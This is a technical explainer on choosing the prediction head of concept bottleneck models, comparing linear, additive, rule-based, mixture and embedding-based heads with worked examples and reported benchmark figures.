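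The arthritis grade may not be a weighted sum of the findings. The findings on the inner and outer sides of the knee are separate concepts, and the grade may depend mainly on the worse side. A knee with severe narrowing on one side would then have nearly the same grade as a knee with severe narrowing on both, but a linear head with equal weights for the two sides would add twice as much for narrowing in the second knee.

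The encoder's mistakes could hide such a misfit until someone corrects them. If the encoder and the head make independent errors, their squared errors add up. Suppose the encoder's mistakes cause an error of 0.40 in the grade, while the head's own error is 0.15 if it is linear and 0.05 if it has three layers:

| Head | Before corrections | After correcting every concept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | √(0.40² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.43 | 0.15 |
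| Three layers | √(0.40² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.40 | 0.05 |

These made-up numbers give the pattern that Koh and colleagues observed, with a small difference before the corrections and a large one afterward.

Leakage could contribute to the problem in the jointly trained model, but it can't explain the same weakness in the independently trained model, whose encoder never learned from the grades. Once all ten scores are corrected, the head receives the kind of input it was trained on, so any remaining error comes from the head or from findings missing from the list. If the linear version still has a larger error then, it has failed the linear-versus-flexible test. Anyone with access to the data can therefore check the hypothesis easily.

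Corrections can also work less well with a linear head for other reasons. Shen and colleagues compared a linear head with a sum of small decision trees on the bird data, where a linear head fits. The linear head was more accurate before corrections, at 79.8% against 75.9%, but the trees were more accurate after corrections to three groups of up to three concepts each. The team attributes this partly to the linear head taking logits, which are harder to correct than the yes/no values the trees take. That explanation doesn't apply to the x-ray model, which accepts the true values directly.

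### Keeping the head linear

If the test shows a gap, a developer can add a concept for the interaction, which lets a linear head fit the task. A developer can also switch to binary scores or train the head independently. The linear head still won't fit the task, but training will no longer distort the concepts to suit it, so the misfit will appear as ordinary label errors.

**Adding a concept.** Bénard and colleagues note that a new concept can approximate an interaction between existing ones. For the cars, it could be "both headlights lit". With weights of 1, 1 and −2 and a cutoff of 0.5, the sums for the four cases are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the head labels every case correctly when given the true concept values. To find a useful interaction, a developer can list the combinations of true values that the linear head gets wrong. For example, a head that counts any lit headlight as a fault is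 wrong only when both are lit.

This works well for a few interactions that people can name. But 112 concepts have 6,216 pairs, and testing all of them on a small dataset would find some that help only by chance. The weights also become harder to read. The weight of 1 on the left headlight now describes its effect only when the right one is off. When the right one is on, lighting the left one also turns on the third concept, so the total effect is 1 − 2 = −1.

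If a user corrects the left headlight from lit to unlit, the added concept "both headlights lit" has to change too. Computing it from the other two concepts, for instance by multiplying their scores, updates it automatically. If the encoder predicts it separately, the three scores can contradict each other, and a user who corrects only one may get the wrong label.

*Explainable fetal ultrasound quality assessment with progressive concept bottleneck models* (2022) computes interactions between pairs of yes/no concepts in this way. A user can still correct the original concepts and inspect the weight given to each pair. However, the model combines several pairs into each new concept, and this mixture is harder to name than "both headlights lit".

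**Binary scores.** An encoder that outputs only 0 or 1 can't score a lit headlight as 0.6 to improve the head's predictions. The developer must then refit the head. Rounding the scores of the jointly trained car model would give its head the true values, but without refitting, the head would get three of the four labels wrong. A refitted linear head would get three right. Binary scores also discard the encoder's uncertainty, so a headlight at 0.51 counts as much as one at 0.99. In the comparison of hard and soft models described earlier, binary scores lowered accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points, but the loss could be larger where a soft model had relied on distorted scores to make up for a misfit.

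**Independent training.** This also gives the encoder no reason to distort its scores, and the head can still take probabilities when the model is in use, but accuracy can fall. Moreau and colleagues compared an independently trained model with a jointly trained one, both with linear heads:

| Task | Independent | Joint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| News topics | 86.6% | 91.0% |
| Illustrated news | 97.3% | 98.1% |
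| Birds, 15 species | 66.2% | 69.8% |

The two models also used different concept losses, so the training order may not explain the whole difference. Some of the joint model's advantage probably came from leakage. On news topics, its leakage score for the label was 0.212, compared with 0.028 for the independent model.

Independent training is a good default when concept labels exist, because the head's errors in predicting the task label show what a linear head can't represent. A developer can add named interactions between concepts one at a time and check whether each improves held-out accuracy. If good accuracy requires dozens of interactions, a nonlinear head may be easier to read.

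## Choosing a nonlinear head and what it costs

When a linear head doesn't fit the task, the obvious replacement is a small multilayer network, like the three-layer head in the original x-ray model. It can represent almost any relation between the concepts and the label, but a person can't read its weights.

### What a multilayer network takes away

This network solves the headlight task, which no linear head can:

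class score = relu(c_1 + c_2) − 2 × relu(c_1 + c_2 − 1)

The concept scores c_1 and c_2 are 1 if the left and right headlights are lit, and relu replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Left lit? | Right lit? | First term | Second term | Class score for "faulty" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

Raising c_1, the left headlight concept, from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the class score when the right headlight is dark and subtracts 1 when it is lit. If the two cases are equally common, the average effect is zero, so the left headlight would look irrelevant in a chart of average effects, even though it determines the answer for any given state of the right headlight.

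Explaining a single car doesn't help much either. Take a car with only its left headlight lit, which has a class score of 1. Its Shapley values depend on the baseline:

| Baseline | Baseline score | Left headlight | Right headlight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both dark | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both lit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the four cases | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first row attributes the fault to the left headlight being lit, and the second to the right one being dark. Contributions in a linear head also change with the baseline, but they all come from the same fixed concept weights, which this nonlinear head doesn't have.

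A person can still correct a concept score and run the network again, but they have to compute the results case by case. If both headlights start dark, lighting either one alone adds 1 to the class score, while lighting both adds 0.

A nonlinear head is also harder to edit. If someone deletes c_1 from the formula, the head labels every car with a lit right headlight faulty, because the effect of the right headlight depended on the left. Deleting a concept from a linear head leaves the effects of the other concepts unchanged.

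*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) calls a model interpretable to a user if the user and the model reach the same results from the same inputs. Checking this for every input requires a table that grows exponentially with the number of concepts. The paper recommends building the head from simple parts with few inputs each, so that a person can check one part at a time.

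### What the alternatives still answer

The main alternatives to a multilayer network differ in how many of the four questions about a head they still answer. Here they are, from the most readable to the least:

| Head | Which concepts count? | How much in this case? | Effect of a correction | What to alter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One curve per concept, added up | Read the curves | Height of each curve | Difference between two heights | A curve |
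| Decision tree or logical rules | Depends on other concepts | Conditions met, but no amounts | Follow the tree or rules again | A condition or outcome |
| A few linear heads, one chosen per input | Read a few tables | Weight × score | Follows from the weights if the choice stays the same | A weight in one table |
| Linear, with weights computed for each input | No fixed answer | Weight × score | Follows from the weights if they stay the same | No fixed weight to edit |
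| Linear, on concept vectors | No fixed answer | A sum over unnamed numbers | Run the model again | No named weight to edit |

### Additive heads

An additive head replaces each weight with a curve:

z_k = b_k + f_k1(c_1) + f_k2(c_2) + … + f_kn(c_n)

*Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) calls these curves shape functions and notes that they can be splines, polynomials or neural networks. Barbiero describes a neural additive model in which each concept-class pair has its own small network, and the score for a class is the sum of the outputs of its networks.

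An additive head keeps most of the useful properties of a linear head. Concept j contributes f_kj(c_j) to the score of class k, whatever the other concept scores are. Correcting the concept score from c_j to c_j′ changes the class score by f_kj(c_j′) − f_kj(c_j), and the effects of several corrections add up. An editor can remove a concept from a class by making f_kj constant.

But the effect per unit is no longer constant. Suppose the curve for "red breast" in the class "robin" stays at 0 up to a score of 0.4, climbs to 3 at 0.6 and then stays flat. Raising the score from 0.4 to 0.6 adds 3, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 adds nothing. A reader therefore has to look at the whole curve, and a head for 200 species with five concepts each has 1,000 curves.

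With a softmax, the ambiguity between classes also grows, because adding the same curve to every class leaves the probabilities unchanged. The safest way to compare gull with hawk is therefore to plot the difference between their curves.

An additive head can't represent interactions. It does no better than a linear head on the headlight task, or on any other task where all the concepts are yes/no.

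### Boosted trees turned into curves

Bénard and colleagues obtain the curves from boosted trees. These are sets of small decision trees, fitted one after another so that each reduces the errors of the earlier ones. They predict well from tables of numbers, but nobody can read a hundred trees at once. The Hoeffding concept bottleneck model converts them into an additive head:

1. Score each image on each concept with CLIP, and rescale the scores so that the lowest in the training set is 0 and the highest is 1.
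2. For each class, fit boosted trees that separate it from all other classes.
3. Decompose the trees' output into one curve per concept, plus interactions.
4. Keep the curves whose outputs vary most across the training images, until the head reaches the chosen NEC (average number of concepts per class).
5. Check whether each remaining curve mostly rises or mostly falls. If at least about 80% of its movement is in one direction, require it to move only in that direction.
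6. Refit the trees with only these concepts and constraints, and shift each curve so that it is 0 at a score of 0.

The third step uses the Hoeffding decomposition (1948), which splits a function into a constant, effects of single inputs, effects of pairs and so on. An interaction between two concepts must average zero for every fixed value of either concept, so anything that one concept explains by itself goes into that concept's curve. The decomposition is unique as long as no concept score is fully determined by the others.

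In the headlight task, if all four cases are equally common, the average class score is 0.5 whether the left headlight is lit or dark, and the same is true of the right one. Both single-concept curves are therefore flat, and all the information about the class is in the interaction. Bénard and colleagues use only the single-concept curves, so their head would give every car the same score. They report that allowing interactions didn't change accuracy on their image datasets, because the selection step always dropped the interactions at a low NEC.

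They also tested how often each head chooses useless concepts. For every concept, they included a degraded copy, made by capping the highest 20% of its scores and adding noise. The copies contain no information that the originals lack. The accuracies below come from fits without the copies, all at an NEC of 5. SigLIP is a model similar to CLIP.

| Images and scoring model | Linear accuracy | Hoeffding accuracy | Planted share, linear | Planted share, Hoeffding |
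| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 41.2% | 60.5% | 72% | 3.8% |
| ImageNet, SigLIP | 54.6% | 68.2% | 24% | 5.4% |
| Birds, CLIP | 44.1% | 40.4% | 72% | 24% |
| Birds, SigLIP | 43.8% | 52.9% | 75% | 15% |

Bénard and colleagues attribute the loss on birds to the small number of training images, about 30 per species, which favors simpler heads. That can't be the full explanation, because with SigLIP the Hoeffding head scored nine points higher on the same photographs.

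The Hoeffding head's advantage on ImageNet may be partly due to how the team fitted the linear head. They used Adam, a general-purpose optimiser, because the dataset is large, but standard optimisers have trouble setting weights to exactly zero. Srivastava and colleagues' linear head, fitted with GLM-SAGA, reached 59.7% on ImageNet with CLIP at the same NEC, although its concept scores came from a trained layer. The aerial-scene results in the previous section are a cleaner comparison because the team used a solver designed for this penalty. In those results, the Hoeffding head's lead almost disappeared at an NEC of 5.

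The choice of additive method also matters. The best-known one, the Explainable Boosting Machine, reached only 11.6% on birds with CLIP at an NEC of 5. The team estimated that one fit on the aerial scenes would take 200 hours with the machine's default settings, so they reduced the number of training rounds, which may have hurt its results. On those scenes, the Hoeffding head took about ten minutes and the linear head about an hour.

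### Why a straight line leads to irrelevant concepts

In many of the curves that Bénard and colleagues found, the class score hardly changes while the concept score is low, then rises or falls steeply around the point where the concept becomes recognisable, and finally levels off. A straight line fits this shape badly. In the previous section's simulation, a linear head compensated for the poor fit by giving weight to an irrelevant concept.

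The planted copies give a linear head the same way out. Suppose a class score should stay at 0 until concept score a reaches 0.6, then rise by 10 per unit. Apart from the noise, a copy cut off at that point has a score b that equals a up to 0.6 and stays at 0.6 from there on. Then the weighted sum

10a − 10b

is exactly right. At a = 0.4, it is 4 − 4 = 0, and at a = 0.8, it is 8 − 6 = 2. The copy adds no information, but it gets a weight of −10. With an additive head, the curve for a can bend by itself. In the earlier simulation, the Hoeffding head explained 99% of the variation and its curve for the irrelevant concept was almost flat.

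Adding such copies made the test especially hard for linear heads. In a second version, the copies were squared, so the linear head could also fit curves by combining a concept with its squared copy. The percentages therefore show how readily a linear head uses such concepts, not how many of them an ordinary concept list contains. But curve fitting can't explain the whole result, because if the linear head always paired a copy with its original, copies would make up at most half of its concepts, not 72%.

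Ordinary concept lists also cause the problem. On CIFAR-10, with an NEC of 10, "horse's foot", "bird's foot" and "feline" counted as evidence for a frog in the linear head. Bénard and colleagues marked 13 positive concepts in that head as clearly irrelevant, and five in the Hoeffding head. Setting the contributions of these concepts to zero lowered the linear head's accuracy from 96.4% to 85.1% and the Hoeffding head's from 96.2% to 95.1%. Some of this difference comes from removing 13 concepts instead of five.

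An additive head doesn't make pruning safe, though. Removing background concepts from the Waterbirds model without retraining reduced its accuracy on waterbirds in front of water from 89% to 36%. An additive head also can't correct errors in the concept scores. In satellite images, the Hoeffding head still counted "recreational activities (swimming, boating)" as evidence for forest, probably because CLIP confuses the blue-green of forests with water.

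### Curves in a Kolmogorov-Arnold layer

Moreau and colleagues learn the curves together with the encoder. Their head is one layer of a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, a neural network with a learned curve on each connection instead of a weight. Each curve is a sum of triangular bumps centered on a grid of concept scores. The height of each bump sets the curve's value at its grid point, and the curve is straight between grid points.

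A Kolmogorov-Arnold head with one layer is an additive head. A second layer applies new curves to the sums from the first, which makes the concepts interact. The headlight network does this, since its class score is a curve applied to c_1 + c_2. A Kolmogorov-Arnold head with two or more layers is therefore about as hard to read as any other multilayer network.

This is the additive head from the previous section, which halved the concept error on illustrated news and reduced leakage about the label by 30%. The team also tested a training loss that penalizes this leakage directly. It reduced leakage by 73%, so it helps more than the head if the main goal is to reduce leakage. The averages in the two comparisons match, which suggests that each comparison pools runs with and without the other change. If so, the 30% is an average over runs with and without the leakage loss, and the reduction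 might be different for a model without that loss.

The curves show where a concept starts to matter and where it stops. For the class "Sports", the curves for "athletic performance" and "championships" rise and then level off, so once an article is clearly about championships, a higher score for that concept adds nothing. Concepts that belong to other classes have flat or falling curves. A linear head can only represent each of these effects as a constant slope.

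However, this head has 780 curves, one for each pairing of its 195 concepts and four classes, and the training loss has no penalty that would flatten most of them. Each curve is readable, but there are too many for anyone to read them all. The Hoeffding head's selection step handles this better.

### Trees, rules and formulas

A decision tree asks one question about a concept at a time, and each answer leads to another question or to a label. For the headlights, it first asks whether the left one is lit and then, on either branch, whether the right one is. This gives four endings, all correct. The same head as logical rules is:

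- If the left headlight is lit and the right one is not, the car is faulty.
- If the right headlight is lit and the left one is not, the car is faulty.

These rules are easier to understand than a linear head with an added concept and a weight of −2. They explain a case by the conditions it met, and anyone can find the effect of a correction by applying them again. But they don't give amounts, so a reader can't tell whether a case was close to the boundary or which condition mattered more.

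Rules become cumbersome when a prediction depends on accumulated evidence. If a diagnosis requires any three of ten findings, a linear head needs ten equal weights and a cutoff, while a set of "and" rules needs 120 rules, one for each group of three.

Long rules also depend on every concept being right. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of head. Rule-based heads did well with short concept lists, but their error rates approached 100% on birds and CIFAR-10, where there were more than 100 concepts. If each concept is correct 95% of the time and errors are independent, all the conditions of a five-concept rule are correct 77% of the time, but those of a 112-concept rule only 0.3% of the time. In a linear head, a wrong concept changes only its own contribution to the class score.

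For numerical labels, a short formula can be better than either rules or curves. In the same study, a program searched for formulas using only operations the user had approved. When the task was to predict a pendulum's horizontal position from pictures, the average error was 3.80 with addition and subtraction alone. With a larger set of operations that included sines, the program found the true formula, 8 × sin(angle) + 10. The average error was then 0.46, the same as with neural network heads, although the formula had six parts and the networks had 706. The formula's error fell to almost zero when the experimenters supplied the true angle.

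### Linear heads whose weights depend on the input

Some heads compute a new set of weights for each input. De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification*, describe such a model, known in later work as LICEM. Its encoder gives each concept a vector of several numbers as well as a score. A neural network turns the vectors into weights between −1 and 1 and into a bias for each class, and the class score is

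z_k(x) = b_k(x) + Σ_j w_kj(x) c_j

For a single input x, this head can be read like any linear head. The contributions add up exactly, and they also predict the effect of correcting a concept score as long as the weights stay fixed. If the encoder recomputes a concept's vector after a correction, the weight changes and the prediction fails.

No single table of weights describes the whole model, and the weights themselves can contain the answer. Suppose a bird classifier has one concept, "has a beak", which always scores 1. The weight network could output a weight of 1 for "gull" when the photograph shows a gull and −1 otherwise. Every prediction would be correct, and every explanation would attribute it to the beak, although the beak provides no information. The explanation would describe the final multiplication accurately but omit the step that determined the answer, which was computing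 the weight from the photograph.

Barbiero and colleagues object that nobody can know in advance which weights such a model will use on new data. They suggest storing a fixed number of weight sets for the model to choose from. The 2026 study of mixtures does this with one to five linear heads and a selector network that picks a head for each input. LICEM's weights for the concept "brown underparts" and the species crested auklet spread continuously around zero, while a mixture of two heads had only two possible weights, which a person can inspect.

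Two linear heads are enough for the headlights. If the right headlight is dark, the class score is c_1, and if it is lit, the score is 1 − c_1. The number of heads needed can grow quickly with the number of concepts. For a smooth relation between n concepts and a label, De Santis and colleagues give an upper bound on the error of M linear heads that is proportional to M^(−2/n). With ten concepts, halving this bound takes 32 times as many heads. Real tasks may need far fewer, because the bound covers the worst case.

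The selector is the weak point because it takes the whole input and could send every faulty car to a head that always outputs "faulty". Using the whole input does help when the concept list is incomplete. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that the selector is a black box. A developer can check how much the prediction depends on it by predicting the label from the selector's choice alone. If this is nearly as accurate as the full model, the weights explain little of the prediction.

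### Heads that take concept vectors

Concept embedding models pass the vectors themselves to the head. As *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* explains, the encoder computes two vectors for each concept from the image, e⁺ for "present" and e⁻ for "absent", and mixes them according to the probability p that the concept is present:

concept vector = p × e⁺ + (1 − p) × e⁻

Suppose a linear head multiplies the two numbers in the vector for "webbed feet" by 2 and −1 to score "gull". Changing p from 0 to 1 changes the class score by the head's weights times the difference between the two vectors:

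| Photograph | e⁺ | e⁻ | Effect of webbed feet on gull |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | (1.0, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.3) | 2 × 0.9 − 1 × (−0.1) = 1.9 |
| Second | (0.2, 0.9) | (0.4, 0.1) | 2 × (−0.2) − 1 × 0.8 = −1.2 |

The head's weights are the same for both photographs, but webbed feet count as evidence for a gull in the first and against it in the second. Both vectors come from the image, so they can also carry information about the species that is unrelated to feet. A linear final layer therefore doesn't make this model readable.

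*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) reports that concept embedding models match or exceed the accuracy of ordinary networks and gain more from corrections than standard concept bottleneck models do. A user corrects a concept by setting p to 0 or 1, and the model then recomputes the label. This suits a doctor who wants to correct the model's mistakes, but not an auditor who has to approve its reasoning in advance.

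### Which head to use

A developer can choose a head by starting with the simplest and moving on only when the data require it:

1. **Start with a linear head.** Compare it with a flexible head on true concept values, as described in the previous section. If the difference is within the margin of error, or too small to matter for the application, keep the linear head. This will usually be the result on tasks like the bird data, where each class has one fixed pattern of concepts.
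2. **If there is a gap and some concepts are graded, try an additive head.** Choose it if it closes most of the gap. With only CLIP scores to go on, compare the two heads at the same NEC and look at which concepts they select. A linear head that needs "streetlights" to recognise a lake is a reason to switch even if its accuracy is acceptable. If all the concepts are yes/no, skip this step.
3. **If a gap remains, look for the interactions.** One or two that people can name are best added to a linear head as new concepts. Rules or a small tree make sense when the label depends on short combinations of reliable concepts, especially if experts already describe the task that way. An arthritis grade set by the worse side of the knee would be an example. If different kinds of input follow different linear patterns, try a mixture of two or three linear heads and test the selector.
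4. **Use a multilayer network only if none of these is accurate enough.** De Santis and colleagues found that this is uncommon. In their comparison, linear mixtures and formulas often matched or beat neural networks as heads, with far fewer parts.

A developer who uses a multilayer head can still say that people can inspect and correct the concept scores, and can report how accuracy changes after corrections, but can't say that people can inspect how the model gets from concepts to label. Bénard and colleagues rule out such heads because they see a readable last step as the point of a concept bottleneck model. That is too strict for a user who only wants to correct concepts, but right for anyone who has to approve the model's decision rule. The same limit on what a developer can claim applies to concept embedding models and to heads that compute new weights for each input, even though their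 last step is linear.
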